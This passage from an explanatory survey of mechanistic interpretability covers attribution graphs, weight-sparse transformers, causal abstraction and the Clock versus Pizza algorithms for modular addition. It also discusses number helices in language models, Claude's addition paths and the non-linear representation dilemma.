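Here *a* is the list of feature activities at a layer, *W* is a learned matrix that turns them into contributions to a later layer, and *ŷ* is the predicted output of the MLP.

Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's errors. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight, so an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1.5 to the next feature. The contributions simply add up, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt.

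In one example, an 18-layer model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. Those features lead to others that promote the output "DAG". Features that are active inside an acronym also support the answer.

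The method leaves a considerable amount unexplained:

- When Ameisen and colleagues ran the largest transcoder for this model in place of the MLPs, it produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.
- To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly. These error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain where they come from.
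- The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes at the cost of 20% of the behaviour explained, and often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
- Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can trace information from one token to another but can't explain why the model moved it. The word "National" seems to do little in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on attention.

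These figures measure different things, so they don't add up to a single share of the computation. Even an exact match on one prompt doesn't prove that the model and its replacement work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed features' directions in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

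Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which features interact to produce attention patterns. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations published replications and extensions of the original method on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas an algorithm is supposed to cover many. To claim that a model has a general procedure for acronyms, researchers would have to find the same structure in graphs for other names. The transcoder's weights apply to every prompt, but they are harder to interpret because they include connections that rarely matter. Ameisen and colleagues still used them to study how a model adds small numbers.

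### Training models to have readable circuits

All these methods start with a network that nobody designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

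They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other unit at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance.

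The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the model outputs the matching mark. Gao and colleagues could follow every connection, which isn't possible for the attention heads in the indirect-object circuit.

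Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head then averages the detector's activity over the text. The head's query is close to zero, so it gives every token about the same weight. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list, and if it is, the model outputs two brackets.

This procedure has a flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it with only one bracket. If a comment before the flat list contains a stray opening bracket, two brackets in 12 tokens give an average of about 0.17, and the model closes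 the list with two brackets instead of one.

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These errors are better evidence for an algorithm than a good score on the original task, because a model that counted brackets would have had the same score without making them. They don't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since another procedure that averages over the text could fail in the same way.

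The main disadvantage of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. The three circuits they interpreted by hand were also among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day. As a possible way to avoid the extra computation, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one and added "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

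*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in dense models. If this holds up, researchers could read part of an algorithm directly from the weights without choosing a task first. But a weight can still take part in several circuits and contribute something different to each.

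Gao and colleagues consider mean ablation an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful. They think full confidence will require a variant of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. This tests the explanation as well as the choice of the circuit's parts.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes that kind of test precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

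In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on a base input, but give some of its units the activations they would have had for a different input, called the source. On a network, this is the same operation as activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a matching intervention on the algorithm and requires both interventions to have the same result.

To set up the comparison, researchers assign a group of the network's units to each variable of the algorithm, and may leave some units out. They also need an alignment map τ, which translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* on these groups,

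$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *N*ᵢ is the network after the intervention, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm *A*. Running the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

#### A worked example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles matches a pair of squares because the objects within each pair are the same, and a circle with a square matches a star with a triangle because the objects within each pair are different. The proposed algorithm sets *B*₁ to 1 if the first two inputs are equal and to 0 otherwise, sets *B*₂ in the same way for the last two, and outputs 1 if *B*₁ equals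 *B*₂.

They also give a small network for the task. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1, its first hidden layer computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

Let *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄. Then *p* is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it isn't, and *q* does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The last step combines these four numbers with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

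*y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*))

The alignment map translates *y* into the answer 1 if *y* is 0 and the answer 0 if *y* is positive. It translates *h*₁ and *h*₂ into *B*₁ = 1 if they are equal and *B*₁ = 0 otherwise, and does the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄ for *B*₂. The weights are −0.99 rather than −1 so that *y* stays slightly above zero when exactly one pair is equal.

We start with (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base input. The first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the answer should be 0. We then replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the values they would have if the first pair were (1, 0), and leave everything else alone.

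| | Base run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| *h*₃, *h*₄ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Next layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Total before the last ReLU | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| *y* | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | 0 | 1 |
| *B*₁, *B*₂ in the algorithm | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | 0 | 1 |

The network's answer changes from 0 to 1 although its input is still (1, 1, 1, 0). The algorithm predicts this change because setting *B*₁ to 0 makes it equal to *B*₂.

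The network's ordinary answers could not have established this. If every input is 0 or 1, the correct answer is 1 whenever the number of 1s is even, so an algorithm that compared the first input with the third, and the second with the fourth, would also give the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. But the network can't be using that algorithm, because its hidden layers lack the information needed to compare the first input with the third. The first pair produces *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 0 whether it is (0, 0) or (1, 1).

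#### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy. They choose many pairs of base and source inputs, make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, and count how often the answers agree:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the two answers agree}}{\text{swaps tested}}$$

The small network scores 100%. With 16 base inputs and 16 source inputs, there are 256 possible swaps of the first pair's hidden state, and the network gives the algorithm's answer for all of them.

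Researchers have to compare a score with what a wrong hypothesis would achieve. In half of the 256 cases, the source's first pair has the same relation as the base's, so the swap shouldn't change the answer. If they had assigned *B*₁ to units with no influence on the output, the answer would never change, and they would still score 50%. A score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence here, and it helps to report separately the cases where the answer should change.

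The small network was also built so that each variable has its own units. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work on a network trained on the same task, in which no direct assignment of units to variables worked. If a network stores *B*₁ in the sum of two units' activations and *B*₂ in their difference, swapping either unit changes both variables. Rotating the activation space by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis, so researchers can swap one variable without changing the other. A rotation of this kind was enough to reveal the algorithm in the trained network. How much transformation to allow is difficult to decide, because with no limits the test becomes far too easy to pass.

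An imperfect score can also be interpreted in two ways. If a network treats one unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer, it could be following the simple algorithm but misrepresenting that pair, or perfectly following a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may still explain more, because simple algorithms tend to better predict what a system will do with new inputs.

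Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and then sees pairs of arrows pointing up or down. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should succeed as soon as she can tell the arrows apart. If she still fails then, her *B*₂ represented something narrower than sameness. A variable in a neural network might likewise exist only for the kind of input researchers used to find it. More powerful search methods make this more likely because they can fit the examples too closely. Geiger and colleagues report an encouraging result from a 2025 study of language models, in which checking for the variables of a known algorithm helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on new versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a new version changed the currency.

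## Can the same representation serve different algorithms?

Addition is a good test case because networks that represent numbers the same way may still compute sums differently. Most of the research uses modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, 9 + 5 = 2 because five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The task has few possible inputs (3,481 pairs if the modulus is 59), so researchers can check every one.

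### Numbers on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition, and found that they turn it into rotation about a circle. Each number enters the network as a separate token, whose initial random vector contains nothing about the number's size or neighbours. Training moves these vectors until they form circles. On one circle, the vector for the number *a* is approximately

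$$E_a = (\cos(wa),\ \sin(wa)), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. If *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, each number is 30° further around the circle than the one before, as on a clock face. If *k* is 5, the step is 150°. A network usually has several circles, each with its own frequency.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but there are many exceptions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that got every unseen sum right. Only 34% of the one-layer models passed their strict test for circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the models that failed arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves.

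Correct answers also tell us little about how a network adds. These networks first memorise the training examples and fail on new sums. Much later, their accuracy on new sums rises suddenly, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their account of the finished algorithm to measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The algorithm had been growing gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor, and the memorised answers disappeared only afterwards. For a while the network had both, and nobody could tell from its answers to the training examples which one had produced them. According to Barez and colleagues, a later theory explains grokking as a competition between the two, and correctly predicted that a network can also lose the algorithm after learning it.

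### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed so that every token always got the same weight. Both solved the task and learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the models ran different algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza.

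Both algorithms represent numbers as points on the same circle. To compute 9 + 5 modulo 12 with a frequency of 1, we place 9 at 270° and 5 at 150°. Clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

Pizza instead averages the two points, (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5), to get their midpoint, (−0.43, −0.25). This midpoint has an angle of 210° and is 0.5 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is also 2.

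Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the right answer for every pair whose midpoint isn't at the centre. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 2 all lie on one line through the centre, at 30° on one side and 210° on the other, and both angles double to 60°. Each of the other answers has its own line. The points closest to a line form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called "Pizza".

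The algorithms give each candidate answer *c* the following scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Pizza's extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5, so the correct answer, 2, scores 1 with Clock and 0.5 with Pizza. The nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.87 with Clock and 0.43 with Pizza. Pizza ranks the answers in the same order but with half the margin.

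This margin disappears when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums are 0 and 10. Pizza's extra factor is zero for both pairs, so every answer gets the same score. Clock still works, because 270° + 90° is 360°, the position of 0, and 240° + 60° is 300°, the position of 10.

A network can get around this by using several circles. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but numbers 29 apart come close. Pizza's extra factor for them is only 0.03 on a circle with *k* = 1, but 0.999 on a circle with *k* = 2, where they are almost next to each other. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, that network reached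 91.4% and the network with ordinary attention reached 100%.

### How a network doubles an angle

Clock needs multiplication, because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Ordinary attention can provide this, since a head multiplies each token's value by a weight that depends on the tokens. Fixed attention can only add the two vectors together. Pizza can manage with that because it needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). To double an angle *t*, it can use the approximation

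|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

For the midpoint (−0.43, −0.25), this gives 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.35. The vector (0.18, 0.35) points to 63°, which is closer to 60° than to any other answer's position.

Real networks use a more complicated version with many units. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but didn't explain how its units do this together. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proposes that the units approximate an integral by adding up many samples of a wave.

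*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in a two-layer network with 512 hidden units that adds modulo 23. Each unit's input weights follow a wave of a single frequency, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase shift. A single unit gives a noisy signal, but the units' phase shifts are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the outputs are added.

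### Tests that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues based two measurements on the differences between the formulas. The first, gradient symmetry, compares the gradients for the two input vectors. Each gradient records how much the score for an answer would change if each number in that vector changed slightly. Pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect. Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. A gradient symmetry of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction.

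The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, as it would with the Pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference doesn't matter.

| | Expected from Clock | Expected from Pizza | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
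| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention and compared the network's scores for every possible answer with the two formulas. Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance and Clock's about 75%. Clock's formula does fairly well because it shares a factor with Pizza's, so a researcher who had tested only Clock's might have accepted it.

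Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. At intermediate shares, a network could use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

### Two algorithms or one?

Two later papers, by overlapping teams, argue that this contrast is misleading. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat Clock and Pizza as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us break one modular sum into several easier ones. For example, to find 9 + 5 modulo 12, we can use the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4, since 12 is 3 × 4. Both remainders are 2. The first narrows the answer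 to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

A modulus of 59 can't be broken up like this because it is prime, but each circle still narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on that circle. In Zhong and colleagues' network with fixed attention, one circle has frequency 17, which puts 3 and 17 on either side of 10, and another has frequency 3, which puts 49 and 30 on either side. If the first circle gives its highest scores to 3, 10 and 17, and the second to 49, 10 and 30, then 10 gets the highest combined score. In this account, both Clock and Pizza provide the partial scores and the network adds them up.

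To test this, McCracken and colleagues replaced the activity of each first-layer unit with the sum of two simple waves, one in *a* and one in *b*. The networks, including transformers with ordinary attention, remained accurate across a wide range of training settings. They also showed that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

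Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the MLP's units. In both networks, these inputs formed a disc, as they would if attention had averaged the vectors, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs would have formed a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point.

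The disc is good evidence against a pure Clock, but the two types of network are not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of networks of each type and found small but statistically significant differences in how the units are arranged. They describe the difference in gradient symmetry between ordinary and fixed attention as "very strong" in a table. They also report that a few first-layer units respond partly to *a* + *b* itself in networks with ordinary attention, so attention does some multiplying.

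A component with less than 1% of the variance can still matter, as in the earlier example of easy and hard features. But when McCracken and colleagues replaced the networks' first-layer units, the networks still got the right answers without this component. The evidence therefore fits a continuum better than two separate algorithms. Networks of both types mostly average the points, and those with ordinary attention add a varying amount of multiplication.

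### What makes two algorithms the same?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Zhong and colleagues use it for what happens on each circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, which they compare to breadth-first search. Breadth-first search explores a set of connected points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. Programmers call it the same algorithm whether the program stores the points still to be visited in a queue or in a linked list.

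This is a reasonable way to use the word, but McCracken and colleagues also place the strategy the networks share at Marr's computational level. If that were right, sharing it wouldn't show that the networks share an algorithm, because two systems can compute the same function by different steps. The strategy seems to fit Marr's middle level better, because it specifies how a network arrives at the sum, and a lookup table could compute the same function without it.

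Causal abstraction can make the comparison more precise. An algorithm with one variable for each circle, recording the answers that circle favours, could be an abstraction of both Clock and Pizza. If we add a variable for the midpoint's distance from the centre, the algorithm fits only Pizza. Shortening the midpoint's vector without turning it should lower Pizza's scores, but Clock has no midpoint to shorten. So whether the two are the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include.

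How much detail we need depends on what we want to predict. The shared strategy may be enough to explain why a network can add pairs it has never seen. But to predict which sums will fail when the network has only one circle left, we have to know whether it averages points or adds angles.

Clock and Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues define them, represent the inputs in the same way but represent the intermediate result differently. After the first step, Clock has a point on the circle, while Pizza has one inside it. A researcher who looked only at the input vectors could therefore describe the circles correctly without knowing which algorithm was running.

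### Number helices in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number with several circles and a line. They call this a helix, because a point that moves round a circle while moving along a line traces a spiral. They model the state for the number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each value of *T* gives a circle that takes *T* steps to go round once. For example, 36 and 86 are at the same point on the circle with *T* = 10 because they have the same last digit, but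 they are on opposite sides of the circle with *T* = 100.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's state for that number. Inserting the real state for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the state predicted by the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. These results support a claim about representation, namely that the model's states carry a number in this form and the model uses it to add.

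The representation probably includes more than the helix. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23, but the general-purpose dimensions worked better for whole-number division by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs read the answer from it. Patching supports this sequence.

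The evidence doesn't fully support the name "Clock". Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, which is the step that distinguishes Clock from Pizza. Both algorithms would produce a point at the angle for *a* + *b*, but researchers could tell them apart by testing sums whose two numbers are opposite on one of the circles. On the circle with *T* = 10, for example, 21 and 36 are opposite, so the signal there for 21 + 36 should be weak if the model uses Pizza and undiminished if it uses Clock.

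Other models may add differently. The helix for *a* + *b* had less effect on Llama's answers than on the other two models' answers, perhaps because Llama's MLPs can multiply two signals directly. Gemma 2 9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it needs extra steps to combine the digits.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied the same three models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and concluded that the models have no single procedure for arithmetic. In their account, particular neurons implement simple rules, such as responding when the result is within a certain range. Each rule slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and the right answer gets the highest score because enough rules support it.

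The two accounts look less opposed at the level of single neurons. Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and peaks at sums ending in 5. After ReLU and a suitable threshold, the neuron would respond only to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. One researcher could describe it as reading from a circle and another as applying a rule about last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that important neurons in GPT-J receive inputs with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

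The disagreement is therefore partly about the level of description, as it was with Clock and Pizza, but some of it can be tested. If the rules are only a neuron-by-neuron description of the helix, moving a number one step along the helix should change the responses of many neurons in a coordinated way. If the rules developed separately, some neurons should respond to patterns that the helix doesn't predict.

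### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They found two main paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum as roughly 92, and the other works out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

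This resembles the strategy that McCracken and colleagues describe, since each path narrows down the answer and only one number fits both. A helix could also support this strategy. On the circle with *T* = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where numbers ending in 5 sit. The linear part of the helix could supply the estimate. But Claude is a different model from the three that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, so the connection to a helix is a hypothesis.

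When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method also gives 95, so neither the answer nor the explanation shows that Claude used a different one. Claude presumably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain addition, while training shaped the two paths because they helped it predict the right number. Claude described the school method only after it had answered. If it had written out the steps first, they might actually have led to the result.

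### Does any of this show a concept of addition?

The circles and helices represent numbers rather than addition. The language models use the helix for subtraction as well as addition, which is some evidence that they have concepts of particular numbers, by the standard that a concept should be useful in more than one task. Clock, Pizza and Claude's two paths are proposed algorithms for addition. A system can carry out such an algorithm without any concept of addition, as a cash register does. A network that only adds modulo 59 doesn't need to represent addition as distinct from other operations, because its weights perform the same operation on every input.

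A language model has to distinguish addition from other operations, so it is a more plausible place to look. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature in Claude for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in text with no explicit addition problem. In one case, the model had to supply the year of a journal article, which it could work out from the volume number. So the model can apply the same piece of arithmetic in different contexts, but that piece covers only certain last digits, not addition in general.

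Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows that it knows something general about addition, but doesn't describe how it produced 95. To show that the answer and the explanation involve the same concept, researchers would need to find a state that changes both when they alter it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for functions that add, which comes close to meeting this test because clamping it changed both.

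## Does finding the algorithm depend on assumptions about representation?

An algorithm operates on variables, so anyone who claims that a network runs one has to say which internal states carry those variables. But on many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on its role in the system, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Geiger and colleagues accept both that we need the variables to identify the algorithm and that the algorithm helps us decide which parts of the network to treat as variables. They warn that if we are too generous about what counts as running an algorithm, we will also make too many claims about representation.

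They illustrate the problem with the equality task. The algorithm described earlier compares *B*₁ (whether the first pair matches) with *B*₂ (whether the second does). In a different circuit, *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *D*₂ works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies *D*₂. No single variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, and *D*₁ has no effect on the output.

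We can still find *B*₁ and *B*₂ in it. Let *B*₁ be *D*₁, and let *B*₂ be 1 if *D*₁ equals *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches but the final answer is 0, the second pair can't match, and *B*₂ is 0 as it should be. Interventions seem to work as well. To change *B*₁ to 0 in this case and leave *B*₂ alone, we have to set *D*₁ to 0 and *D*₂ to 1. The output changes to 1, which is what the algorithm gives when *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 0.

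But the output changed only because we changed *D*₂, which is the circuit's answer. Our translation compared *B*₁ with *B*₂ and wrote the result into the circuit. The circuit runs the algorithm and has a state that represents whether the second pair matches if, and only if, we allow translations like this.

### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task if we put no limits on how we translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

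In their version of causal abstraction, the alignment map φ turns the activations of a layer into an equal number of new coordinates, and some of these coordinates belong to each variable of the algorithm. The map must be reversible. To intervene on a variable, researchers apply the map to the activations from a base input and a source input, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and reverse the map:

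$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

The network then continues from *h*′, as in any interchange intervention.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all possible texts can, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network never completely loses information about its input.
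- At every layer, for each possible output, some activation vector would make the network produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works by building a map that contains the answers. Suppose the equality task has 16 possible inputs, numbered 0 to 15, and a layer represents each one differently. We choose a map with two coordinates that both store the number of the whole input. The first coordinate belongs to *B*₁ and the second is spare. Let the base be input 14, in which neither pair matches, and the source be input 0, in which both pairs match. The swap changes the base's coordinates from (14, 14) to (0, 14), a combination that no real input produces.

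We can use the numbering to work out the answer the algorithm should now give. The 0 means that *B*₁ is 1, and the 14 means that the second pair doesn't match, so the answer is 0. We therefore design the map to send (0, 14) to an unused activation vector that makes the network output 0. We do the same for the other 239 mixed combinations, giving each its own vector so that the map stays reversible. We never run out of vectors, because the states that arise from real inputs and swaps can be listed one by one, while the vectors that produce any given output are too numerous to list.

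The resulting map is a lookup table for the algorithm, and we could build an equally good one for a different algorithm. We therefore learn nothing about how the network solves the task from finding such a match.

The assumption that inputs stay distinct matters because no map can recover a difference that a layer has erased. The small hand-built network for the equality task violates this assumption, which is why we could rule out a rival algorithm for it. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a trained network, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that produced the same state. Trained networks may compress unneeded information until it is very hard to read, but the theorem is only about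 whether that information is still there.

### Matching networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned from examples. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps that can only rotate or reflect the activation space, and nonlinear maps made from a reversible neural network.

One experiment used the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. In the earlier example, the order so far is Mary, John, John, so the pattern is ABBA and the answer is the first name, Mary. Sutter and colleagues intervened halfway through Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters.

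With a nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest models, which couldn't do the task even after full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the map determines the state from which the network continues after a swap. Without a swap, the map φ and its inverse cancel out, and a random model is as bad at the task as before.

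The other experiment used a version of the equality task in which each object is a list of four numbers. Randomly initialised networks with three hidden layers reached over 80% with the most complex map. In trained networks, a linear map gave a much worse match with the two-comparison algorithm in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher might conclude that the network had already combined *B*₁ and *B*₂ by then. The match was nearly perfect in every layer with a nonlinear map. The choice of map therefore affected both whether the network seemed to have the variables and where they seemed to be.

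Sutter and colleagues could not find an accurate map for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. When they reduced the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map got over 99% of those 1,000 right, so it could memorise a small set of swaps but not learn the full pattern.

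They traced this to how the trained network arranges its states. Inputs with the same values of *B*₁ and *B*₂ can produce states that are extremely close together. In the third layer, the closest pair with the same values was about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair with different values was about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. Among the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about two. The states still contain information about which objects were in the input, but they are organised around the two comparisons. The difficulty of fitting the wrong algorithm is therefore fairly good evidence for the two-comparison account.

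### The dilemma

The paper's title refers to a choice between two unsatisfactory options. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume the linear representation hypothesis holds for the variables they are looking for and will miss any that are stored another way. If they allow every map, they can find any algorithm in any network. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

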